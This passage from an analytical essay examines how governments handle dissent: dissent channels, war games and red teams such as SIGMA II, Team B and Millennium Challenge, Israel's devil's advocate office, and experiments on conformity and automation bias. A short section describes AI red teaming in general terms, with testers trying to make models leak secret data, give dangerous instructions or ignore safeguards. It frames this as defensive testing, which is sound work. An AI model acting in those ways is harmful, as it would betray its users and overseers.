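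Defenders can reply that a channel leaves a record and forces someone to respond. Ball's colleagues kept his 1964 memorandum from Johnson for over four months. The 1998 rules would have required them to send a dissent to the Secretary immediately and to answer it. The record can also outlast officials who would rather forget it. Congressional investigators asked about the Kabul cable two years later, and the department declassified many early messages in 2018. But a record mainly helps with later decisions, and disclosing authors' names can deter future dissenters.

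The reply is convincing only where the answer addresses the argument. A courteous letter from Policy Planning could leave everyone as satisfied as Ball's colleagues were without addressing the dissent, whereas the regulator's panel has to say whether the calculation is right. Nobody has shown that having a channel makes people speak up less in meetings, and Berndt and Holzer say that most dissent at the State Department still happens in ordinary memos and conversations. Even there, dissent can come too late, because the department's rules for clearing ordinary papers allow the office in charge to seek a final decision without waiting for a slow colleague to agree or dissent.

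## Track records: red teams and devil's advocates

A dissent channel depends on someone deciding to object. Governments also order people to object, so that a plan is criticized even when everyone involved is satisfied with it or afraid to speak up. They do this in four main ways.

| Form | Who sets the task | What the critics see | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | Usually the commander or agency head who will use the plan | The plan and, ideally, the intelligence behind it | The planning staff, if the commander insists |
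| Devil's advocate | A standing order, or whoever chairs the meeting | The finished estimate and whatever files the advocate can open | Usually nobody |
| Competing analysis team | A senior official who doubts the existing estimate | The same raw data as the original analysts | The official who has to choose between two reports |
| War game | A headquarters or planning office | A scenario that the game's staff wrote | Usually nobody |

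People use the terms "red team" and "devil's advocate" loosely. Many war games include a red team that plays the enemy, and Israel's devil's advocate office has done several of the jobs these terms describe.

### SIGMA II and the bombing of North Vietnam

In 1964 officials in Washington were debating a theory, associated with Walt Rostow, that bombing North Vietnam would save the South. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tested it in two war games. In SIGMA I, held in April, most players were mid-ranking officers and civilians. When the American side escalated, the North sent more troops south. The Americans then had to choose between a much larger war, which might bring in China, and a retreat that would damage their prestige.

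The organisers of SIGMA II, held in September, recruited people who would advise on the real decision, including McGeorge Bundy, the Air Force chief Curtis LeMay and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Earle Wheeler. The American side destroyed every target on its initial list in North Vietnam, mined the harbour at Haiphong and called up six more divisions. The communist side avoided a direct fight, shelled American airfields and kept sending men south. Most North Vietnamese lived in farming villages that could largely feed themselves, so the loss of factories did not cripple the country. Ford calls the result a stalemate. Robert Myers, one of the CIA's players, concluded afterwards that sending up to five American divisions "would not materially change the situation" either.

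Parts of the game were remarkably accurate. In it, the United States sent a Marine force to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965, ten days before Johnson sent a real one on 8 March. But *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) found no evidence that the results of the SIGMA series ever got past McNamara to the President. LeMay, Bundy and McNamara all attacked the games. LeMay's side complained that the designers had given too little weight to airpower, and McNamara thought they put human emotions ahead of rational calculations of damage.

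The critics were partly right, because a war game cannot prove how a real enemy will behave. Americans played Hanoi's leaders, and they held out under bombing because they thought Hanoi would. LeMay also wanted a short, overwhelming air campaign, whereas Johnson eventually ordered a gradual one. But McNamara's objection was weak, because whether North Vietnam would give in depended on how much its leaders were willing to suffer, which no one could determine by calculating damage.

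A better briefing also might not have changed Johnson's mind. On 30 December 1964 he cabled his ambassador in Saigon that he had never felt the war would be won from the air, and that he was ready to send more troops instead. He already agreed with what the game had found about air power, and would have needed to hear what it had found about ground forces. Schneider and Ganz credit the games with shaking the confidence of CIA director John McCone and of George Ball. The evidence is good for Ball, who cited SIGMA I when he asked Rusk why the government was still considering air strikes. It is weaker for McCone, who, according to his former assistant, hated war games and attended one session of SIGMA II only because other senior people would be there.

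That November Johnson asked a working group under William Bundy, McGeorge's brother, to draw up options for attacking the North. Its panel of intelligence officers judged that bombing would probably not make Hanoi reduce its support for the Viet Cong. Rusk, McNamara and William Bundy left this out when they briefed the President on 19 November, and the group's final report two days later omitted the panel's disagreement. Ford took part in SIGMA I and opposed the bombing, so he is not a neutral witness, but the omission is easy to check in the documents. The group had been told to recommend how to expand the war, so a finding that expansion would not work had no obvious place in its report.

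### Team B and the Soviet threat

The best-known competing analysis made an estimate worse. In the mid-1970s critics accused the CIA of underestimating Soviet forces, with some justification, since its 1960s estimates of how many missiles Moscow would build had been too low. In 1976 CIA director George H. W. Bush let outside experts see the agency's classified data and write rival reports. Three panels covered Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The name "Team B" usually refers to the third panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

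Pipes's panel argued, reasonably, that CIA analysts counted weapons carefully but assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The panel then replaced that assumption with its own, that Moscow was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and interpreted the evidence to fit. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had about 235. When the panel found no evidence of a new system for detecting American submarines without sound, it suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. This reasoning made the panel's claims impossible to disprove, because it treated even a lack of evidence as support.

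The organisers deliberately chose panel members with a darker view of Soviet intentions than the agencies held, and the panel's own report acknowledged this. The organisers commissioned no third team to argue that the CIA was too pessimistic. The debate was also uneven, because Pipes brought Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, while many of the CIA's analysts were young and junior.

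The official estimate that December was gloomier than its predecessors. Pipes thought his panel had caused the change, while CIA officials attributed it to new evidence. Leaks to the press also gave the panel unplanned public influence. In 1989 the CIA reviewed its record and found that it had overestimated the pace of Soviet modernisation in every year from 1974 to 1986. Team B cannot have caused all of this error, which began before the panel existed, but it pushed the agency to go higher when its estimates were already too high. The panel on air defences, which had a narrow technical question, caused far less controversy.

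### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, the US Joint Forces Command spent about $250 million on an exercise that combined live troops with computer simulation. The command wanted to test new ideas about fighting with networked sensors and precision weapons. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led the red team, which represented an unnamed country in the Persian Gulf.

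After the American side demanded his surrender, Van Riper attacked first. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger so that the Americans could not intercept them, then overwhelmed the fleet's defences with cruise missiles and small boats. In the simulation, 16 American ships were sunk, including an aircraft carrier. In a real war, perhaps 20,000 sailors and Marines would have been aboard.

The controllers refloated the fleet and continued the exercise. They ordered the red team to switch on air-defence radars where the Americans could destroy them, and forbade it to fire on aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper stepped down as commander when he found that his staff were receiving instructions that contradicted his own. The American side won, and the command announced that the exercise had largely supported its ideas.

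There were good reasons to restart. Thousands of live troops had a training schedule to keep, and ending the exercise in its first days would have wasted most of the money. Defenders also argued that the simulation had put the fleet unrealistically close to shore, and a defeat that depended on this would be poor evidence about real ships. But the command could have recorded the defeat as a finding, investigated it, and then restarted to continue the training. It was wrong to constrain the red team and still treat the American victory as evidence for the new ideas. The command later conceded in its own report that the controllers had restricted the red team until the outcome was scripted.

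### Israel's devil's advocate

Israel has kept a devil's advocate longer than almost any other country. Egypt and Syria's attack in October 1973 surprised Israel, partly because its military intelligence agency, Aman, was convinced that they would not attack. After an official commission examined the failure, Aman set up an office to challenge its own assessments.

According to Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, experienced officers in the devil's advocate office wrote papers against the assessments of Aman's analysts and sent them directly to its director and all major decision-makers. They also wrote about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thought unlikely. Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo criticising his own department, but few did. Kuperwasser suggests this was because the official assessments already included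 their views. Fear could also explain why so few wrote them, and Kuperwasser was poorly placed to tell which explanation was right because he had run the research division whose work the memos criticised.

By 2023 the office had shrunk to one civilian employee of the military and a few reservists, according to Hanauer and Connell (2024) in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*. Its head still issued four warnings that September, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He sent notes to senior military and political leaders on the 21st and 26th, spoke at an annual intelligence meeting on the 26th, and presented his case to the head of Aman on the 27th. He argued that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia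 and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, killing about 1,200 people there.

He described these warnings in a letter two months after the attack, when he had strong reason to stress his foresight. But he had put two of them in writing beforehand and distributed them widely, so the main facts are probably right. It is less clear what he predicted. The confrontation he warned of could have meant a few days of rocket fire, which had happened many times. The Jerusalem Post reported that the military's own investigations found the main failure was that nobody at any level had seriously considered a mass invasion. A leader who fully accepted the September notes might still have prepared for the wrong kind of attack.

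Other parts of the same organisation had better evidence of an invasion. Aman had a captured Hamas plan for a large assault, which it called Jericho Wall. A sergeant in its signals intelligence unit warned in an email that Hamas had practised the plan and knew how to carry it out, and a lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded imaginary to him. Border sentries, mostly young women, reported men with maps studying the fence and digging beside it, at first once or twice a week and eventually almost constantly. Hanauer and Connell cite a report that a senior commander threatened one sentry with a court-martial if she kept talking about "nonsense".

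The devil's advocate had access to the head of Aman, but the reasons he gave were mostly diplomatic. The sergeant and the sentries had seen the preparations but could not get their warnings past middle-ranking officers. Nobody combined his access with their evidence. If the office had been responsible for collecting dissent from below, its head might have taken the captured plan, the sergeant's email and the sentries' log into the same room on 27 September. That would have been more useful than giving him more staff. Hanauer and Connell doubt that any number of staff would have persuaded leaders who were so sure that Hamas wanted quiet.

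Explanations for their certainty differ. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, sees the faults of 1973 recurring, including groupthink, contempt for the enemy and more confidence in technology than in cultural understanding. Roni Numa, a general who investigated the failures, also blames reliance on technology, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) puts more weight on political leaders, whose priorities determine whether they challenge, discount or ignore warnings. The political explanation fits the devil's advocate's experience best, because his notes reached the politicians.

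An independent inquiry might settle more of this. However, Helm (2026) reported in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that Israel still had no state commission three years after the attack. Critics fear that evidence is disappearing. Even a good inquiry may change little. Roll finds in *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel?* that earlier reviews of Israel's defence institutions brought no far-reaching reform, because the agencies resisted and senior politicians lacked the resolve to overrule them.

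### Red teaming in the United States after 2001

The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, CIA director George Tenet set up a small group called the Red Cell. He wanted it to tell him things that other analysts did not and to make senior officials uncomfortable. Its analysts wrote short, speculative papers, sometimes from an enemy's point of view, and did not need the rest of the agency to agree on the text. In a 2010 paper that WikiLeaks published, they asked what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. Such papers can help readers imagine more possibilities, but a busy official can also enjoy one and put it aside because it does not contradict any particular estimate.

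Congress required alternative analysis in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, after intelligence agencies had been wrong about Iraq's weapons. The law requires the Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies carry out "red-team analysis" of their conclusions "as appropriate", which lets the agencies decide when to do it. The analytic standards that followed require analysts to consider plausible alternatives. Hanauer and Connell cite a RAND study which found that reports using such techniques covered a broader range of outcomes than others did. This is a benefit, but it does not mean the reports were right more often.

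The Army opened a school for red teams, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in 2004. Its instructors taught officers to find the assumptions in a plan and to keep the highest-ranking person from setting everyone's opinion. In one exercise, each member of a staff writes down a view before anyone speaks. In another, called a premortem, they imagine that the plan has already failed and explain why. These methods cost little money and need no special office, but a graduate back at a headquarters still needed a commander who wanted criticism. The Army closed the school in 2021, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of staffs with and without its graduates.

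The legal requirement remains, but several related posts and offices have been abolished. The Director of National Intelligence abolished the post of national intelligence officer for warning in 2011, arguing that every analyst was responsible for warning. Hanauer and Connell object that analysts get little or no training for it. In March 2025 Hegseth ordered the closure of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which had studied long-term military competition for half a century, and asked for a plan to rebuild it in a new form. That August, Gabbard's cuts eliminated the National Intelligence Council's group on long-range futures. Both offices employed people to question current assumptions, though neither was strictly a red team. The CIA does not publish the Red Cell's size or how often its papers have changed an estimate.

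### What separates the teams that mattered

Project Solarium, in 1953, was one successful case. President Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about how to deal with the Soviet Union, so he had three teams each argue for a different strategy, ranging from continued containment to rolling back Soviet power. The teams had several weeks and access to secret intelligence, then presented their cases to Eisenhower and his senior officials. The strategy he approved that autumn kept containment and rejected the most aggressive option. He may have preferred containment from the start, in which case the exercise mainly won over his colleagues, but they had at least heard the alternatives from people who had worked hard on them.

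Team B had the CIA's secrets and still got the bombers wrong, so access to data was not enough to make a team useful. Good timing was not enough either, since SIGMA II ended almost six months before sustained bombing began. Solarium's clearest advantage was its sponsor. Eisenhower had an open question he wanted answered, and he attended the presentations himself. Nobody with Johnson's authority had asked what SIGMA II would find, and the Israeli notes went to everyone, but no particular person had to reply. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a 2024 review of a book about the Israeli office, reports that the office's effectiveness depended heavily on how much the head of Aman trusted the person who ran it.

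A warning can also lose its influence when its sponsor leaves, because later planners can disregard it. In 1999 the American command for the Middle East held a war game called Desert Crossing on what would follow an invasion of Iraq. Before the 2003 invasion, Anthony Zinni, the general who had led the command in 1999, called his old headquarters to suggest reviewing the results and was told that nobody had heard of the game. Another general, Victor Renuart, recalled that planners did consider it but rejected its conclusions because it called for far more armoured forces than they wanted to send.

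A team must also be independent of the plan's owner. In Millennium Challenge, Joint Forces Command controlled the rules of an exercise testing ideas it was promoting. But a team that is independent of the plan's owner can still depend on somebody else. Pipes's panel was independent of the CIA's analysts, yet its organisers had chosen members who would reach a particular kind of answer. Solarium avoided this by assigning several positions at once. These are a few famous cases, most of them remembered because something went wrong, so they can suggest which factors matter but not how much.

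### Why success is hard to see

If Israel had believed its devil's advocate and moved several battalions to the Gaza border, Hamas might have called off the attack. Many people would have concluded that he had raised a false alarm. It is similarly hard to credit a red team that persuades a commander to drop a bad plan, because nobody sees the plan fail. Staff may also quietly fix a plan's weaknesses before the red team arrives, and few commanders want to publicise how bad the first draft was.

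A good outcome does not settle whether a red team was useful either. In 2011 CIA analysts believed that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and some put the probability as high as 95 per cent. Shortly before the raid, a separate team reviewed the evidence, and its lowest estimate was about 40 per cent. President Obama treated the question as roughly even odds and approved the raid. Bin Laden was there, so the more confident analysts were closer to the truth. But the review was useful if it led Obama to approve only a raid he could justify at 50 per cent.

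People whose job is to object can also have a poor track record even if they predict every surprise. Suppose a devil's advocate office writes 50 papers a year, each predicting a break with what the analysts expect, and one break happens every two years. Even if the office predicts every break, 99 of its 100 papers over those two years will look wrong. A general who ignores them all will nearly always be right. He also learns nothing from the fact that the office objects, since objecting is its job. This may partly explain why assigned dissent has a weak effect in experiments. Only the evidence in a paper can distinguish it from the other 99, so someone has to read and answer each one.

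In the book that INSS reviewed, David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza therefore propose judging the office by whether it makes analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence, even if its own predictions don't come true. This test is fairer to the critics but too easy to pass, because an office could produce lively arguments for years without changing a single assessment. A better record would list each challenge, the reply, and any change to the estimate or the plan, so that a later reviewer could check whether those changes were improvements.

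### The other meaning of red teaming

AI developers also use the term "red teaming", but usually to mean searching for a model's failures before its release. The usage comes partly from computer security, where a red team tries to break into a network so its owner can fix the weaknesses. Testers may try to make a model reveal secret data, give dangerous instructions or ignore its safeguards. For a military decision-support system, they might feed it false sensor reports or disguise an ambulance as a troop carrier. The developers record what goes wrong, fix what they can and test again.

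Red-team testing is necessary, but an officer cannot use it to determine whether a particular recommendation is wrong. If testers try 3,000 realistic cases and find no serious error, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of serious errors is below one in 1,000. A system that makes 200 recommendations a day could still make a serious error every five days on average. The calculation also assumes that real cases resemble the test cases, but an enemy will look for situations that the testers missed.

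A model can also pass every test and still give bad advice because someone gave it the wrong goal, such as the 30-day definition of success in the hypothetical border crisis. Finding that fault takes someone who knows the adversary and the minister's aims.

Criticising individual recommendations may be getting harder. Sternberg and his colleagues warn that the Israeli office was already tiny compared with the intelligence organisation it examined, and that more data and automation widen the gap. Its staff cannot read everything, often lack the technical skills to question an algorithm, and face colleagues who increasingly trust quantification. A critic, whether a person or an AI model, could concentrate on the few recommendations with the most serious consequences.

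## Experiments on dissent in groups and on people advised by machines

Psychologists can run the same meeting many times and change one thing, such as whether anybody objects. Their groups are small and the stakes are usually trivial, but their experiments can show cause and effect in a way that a few famous cases cannot. Historians, for example, cannot rerun the meetings of 1965 without George Ball to see what difference he made.

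### What one ally does for a doubter

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the classic experiments on conformity, which date from the early 1950s. Asch seated seven to nine male college students in a classroom and asked them which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. People who worked alone made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. In the groups, all the students except one were working for Asch, and they gave the same wrong answer aloud on 12 of the 18 rounds. The real subject answered after hearing most of them.

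The 123 subjects went along with the majority in 36.8 per cent of their answers on those rounds, an average of between four and five errors each. About a quarter never gave in, while a few gave in nearly always. In interviews afterwards, some said they had concluded that the group was right. Others had not wanted to spoil the results, and some had thought their disagreement showed a personal defect that they had to hide. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often he had done so. A minister who asks her staff after a meeting whether they felt free to object may therefore get a sincere answer that is wrong.

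Subjects made errors 3.6 per cent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three. Larger majorities, of up to 15, added little.

Asch then gave the subject an ally who answered correctly, and errors fell to roughly 9 per cent, about a quarter of their previous level. Errors also fell to 9 per cent in another version, where the dissenter chose a line even further from the right length than the majority's. The dissenter apparently helped by breaking the majority's unanimity, and did not have to be right. A dissenter whose wrong answer was closer to the truth than the majority's reduced the majority's effect by only about a third.

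How subjects lost their ally also mattered. In one version, the ally answered correctly for six rounds, during which 18 of 27 subjects were completely independent, and then joined the majority. Subjects then made about as many errors as those who had never had an ally. When the ally instead left the room, supposedly to see the dean, errors rose less. By analogy, an institution that pressures a dissenter into recanting in public may silence more of his colleagues than one that transfers him, though Asch tested only students judging the lengths of lines.

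Later researchers have mostly confirmed the basic result. *The power of social influence* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) that found an average error rate of 25 per cent across 44 strict replications. This is lower than Asch's figure but still far above 1 per cent. Most of those replications used male American students, as he had. More recent studies found error rates of 25 per cent among 40 male students in Japan and 35 per cent among 95 students in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Another Japanese team used polarised glasses to show people in the same room different lines, so it needed no actors. It found conformity among 16 women but none among 10 men, though these groups are too small to show a difference between the sexes.

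*Manufacturing Pessimism* objects that psychologists usually present these experiments as evidence of conformity, although roughly two-thirds of the answers given under pressure were independent. It adds that some subjects may have conformed because they were unsure what they saw, not because they feared disapproval. Both points are fair, and the second affects how to help an analyst who hesitates to dissent. She needs better evidence if she doubts her own judgement and protection if she fears her colleagues' reaction.

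### Sincere and assigned disagreement

If even a mistaken dissenter frees other people to speak, an institution could appoint someone to disagree at every meeting. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether an appointed dissenter works as well as a real one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case. Each learned that two others shared her preference for a low sum, and that a third either agreed or wanted a high sum. Some participants believed the dissenter meant what he said, while others knew the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate.

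Nemeth's team wrote all the arguments in advance and gave the dissenter the same ones in both conditions, so any difference in participants' reactions had to come from whether they thought he was sincere. Afterwards each participant listed her thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted how many were her own and how many paraphrased somebody else.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that people who faced a devil's advocate in an earlier study mostly thought of more support for the view they already held, which partly defeated the advocate's purpose. The 2001 experiment compared the number and quality of solutions that people produced when they faced a devil's advocate or a sincere dissenter. The advocate's real opinion was either known to match his assigned position, known to contradict it or unknown. The sincere dissenter did better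 than all three kinds of advocate, including the one who was known to believe his own argument.

Nemeth's explanation in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* is that someone who truly disagrees stimulates others' thinking, whereas nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending. Colleagues who question a sincere dissenter may discover a fact or assumption they had missed, but a role-player may have nothing more to add.

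Assigned dissent may still be better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis covered devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, in which one side builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions and the two sides debate. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, cite it as evidence that such techniques improve group decisions. But they point out that the techniques also make a discussion more structured, which could account for some of the benefit. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task. The groups that used a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than those that used dialectical inquiry, but took longer to produce a plan.

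Nemeth's and Schwenk's results are compatible, because Nemeth compared assigned dissent with sincere dissent, while Schwenk compared assigned dissent mainly with no dissent. Together they suggest that a chair should first look for someone who actually disagrees, and appoint an advocate only if nobody does. This is another reason for an office like Israel's devil's advocate to collect dissent from lower ranks.

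### When members hold different facts

Members of a ministry's staff see different reports, whereas everyone in Asch's classroom could see the same lines. Psychologists call a problem a hidden profile when the facts everyone shares favour one option, but facts held only by individual members show that another is better. The members can find the right answer only by pooling what they know. A staff is in this position when only one railway analyst knows that no field hospitals have moved.

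Groups are bad at such problems. In the first experiment of this kind, in 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus found that 83 per cent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts. When the researchers divided the facts among the members, only 18 per cent did.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, groups often start negotiating over members' initial preferences before they have gone through the evidence. Second, when they do discuss evidence, they hear more of what several members already know, partly because a fact known to more people has more chances to be mentioned. If each member has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact he knows, a fact that three members know will come up 66 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one knows. People also tend to mention and repeat facts that support their own preference.

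Researchers took a long time to show that disagreement helps groups make better decisions. Stasser and Titus expected it to, but only 12 per cent of their groups with two factions found the best option, compared with 24 per cent of those that started out in agreement. In a 2002 experiment, by contrast, three-member groups solved the problem 50 per cent of the time when each member preferred a different option, 5 per cent of the time when there was one dissenter, and never when all three agreed. But there were only three options, so whenever all three members disagreed, one of them already had the right answer.

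Schulz-Hardt and colleagues removed this flaw by adding an option. They had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates, one of whom was the best on the full evidence. Groups whose members all first preferred the same inferior candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began in disagreement did significantly better, even when every member's first choice was wrong, and better still when one member's was right. A lone dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split. Groups that disagreed did better mainly because they discussed the case more intensively. They were also somewhat less biased in the facts they raised.

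This is better evidence for protecting dissent than the famous cases are, because it doesn't rely on dissenters who turned out to be right. The groups improved because someone held facts that the others lacked, and a longer discussion brought them out. Dissent is therefore unlikely to help when all the members have read only the same screen, since they can argue at length without learning anything new.

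### How cadets and civilians used a machine's advice

A person who disagrees with software faces a different kind of pressure, because software can't be offended and may have a better record than she does. Kahn and colleagues ran what they call the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military group. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, judged from the taper of the wings, the wing tips and the tail whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. They first did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right. In the next ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds and could see only part of the aircraft.

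In each round the cadet gave an answer, usually received a recommendation, and could then change the answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and was labelled as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or younger who had attended university and had done the same task in an earlier survey across nine countries.

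The main results come from the easier rounds, in which a participant could check the AI's advice against a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted chance of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

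The two sets of figures for following wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. The 8.3 and 18.2 per cent cover only rounds in which the AI was wrong, and come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. About half of the advice was wrong, so the second pair is about twice the first. An institution should care more about the second pair, because it wants to know what its staff will do when the machine is wrong.

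The figures for rejecting right advice need even more care. Only about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, roughly 258, had right advice, so the rejection rate as a share of all rounds could not have gone much above 50 per cent. Taken literally, 229 rejections out of 258 would mean that cadets refused right advice almost nine times in ten. The counts make sense only if "rejected" means "did not switch", which includes people whose first answer was already right.

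A rough correction is possible if the cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as in the practice rounds. Right advice then contradicted them in only about 59 rounds, and they switched in about 29 of those, or half. The true number is uncertain because the real rounds were harder than the practice ones. Still, the counting method seems to largely explain the paper's findings that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice, and that cadets and civilians were equally averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, writing that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer.

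The evidence that cadets followed wrong advice less often is stronger. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the predicted rates, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians, do not overlap. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the difference, but say they cannot prove it. Differences in skill or timing could also explain the result. The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, so many of them had little reason to prefer their own answer to anybody's advice. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only crudely. Within the model, neither practice scores nor background in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became common, and the cadets took it three years later.

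Cadets paid more attention than civilians to how well the adviser had been tested. Across all the advice, cadets switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was labelled well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was labelled still in testing. Civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases. Responding to an adviser's test record is a good habit, but it did not help the cadets here because the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either label.

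The experiment probably understates how often people would follow a good system when it is wrong. Its advice was right half the time on a two-way choice, which is no better than a coin toss, and ten rounds are too few to give people the long experience of success that leads them to stop checking. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Every participant worked alone, so no colleague could notice a mistake.

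### Knowledge, stakes and trust

The civilians came from a larger study of how reliance on AI varies with knowledge of it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in the United States, China, Russia and six other countries, and scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent as scores increased, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

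If they are right, a short introductory course on AI could make staff more gullible than no course would. But this curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Its upper end also depends on relatively few people, since three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. And the study compared people with different backgrounds at one time, so it cannot show what would happen to the same people after a course.

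Senior officers say that their trust in a system depends heavily on what it does. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a scenario at once to estimate how much each one matters. Each officer rated nine imaginary uses of AI in a large war. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when a person shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust by 0.31 at their highest level. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1.

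One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Anyone who acted on that would sometimes show algorithm aversion. But the survey measured officers' stated trust, not their behavior. The scenarios also listed how many civilians had died and how much the AI had contributed to the mission, which an officer would not yet know when deciding whether to accept a recommendation.

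*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel that used a replica of an AI targeting system. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was especially clear when the strike would do a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

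This is evidence against the common assumption that people will approve whatever a targeting system proposes. But a preference for human sources is a mistake only if the software is at least as reliable, and participants' willingness to approve a strike does not show whether the recommendations they turned down were good or bad. Participants also knew that they were in a study, and a reader of Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), which reprints the abstract, wondered whether they would have behaved differently without scrutiny. An officer reviewing his hundredth target of the night might well be less careful. Other research has also found people using a machine less than its designers intended. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes a simulation in which participants did not always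 take the AI's data into account.

The results from West Point and Israel may both be right, because the stakes differed. Naming an aircraft in a survey harms nobody, but approving a strike on a building full of people is a grave act even in a simulation. Shereshevsky argues that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high. An institution therefore cannot assume that its staff trust machines too much or too little. It would have to test them on realistic cases with known answers, giving right advice in some and wrong advice in others, and count how often they follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

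### Remedies

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but they seem to help mainly when people trust a system too little. In the Israeli experiments, more information about a recommendation made people as willing to accept it from software as from a human officer. Similarly, in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment with uncrewed vehicles, explanations corrected undue rejection but not undue acceptance. Explanations are therefore worth trying for a commander whose staff ignore a good system, but they are a poor safeguard for staff who already trust the system too much.

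Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the advice and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For the railway analyst, verifying a forecast independently would mean opening the original rail reports, not just reading the system's explanation of its reasoning.

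Another common proposal is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Everyone in the two aircraft experiments did this, and the civilians still followed wrong AI advice about 18 per cent of the time in the easier rounds, so recording a judgement first does not eliminate automation bias. It may reduce the bias, but these experiments cannot show that, because nobody saw the advice first. A proper test would show half the participants the advice before they answered. It would also have to count how often participants rejected correct advice, since people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. There seems to be no test of this kind with military staff published in 2025 or 2026.

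Recording judgements first also reveals disagreement. Suppose six analysts write down their estimates before they open the system, and two of them differ sharply from its forecast. The chair then knows whom to question. If all six see the forecast first, the two doubters may adjust their estimates without telling anyone, and the group will lose the kind of disagreement that made Schulz-Hardt's groups discuss their evidence properly.

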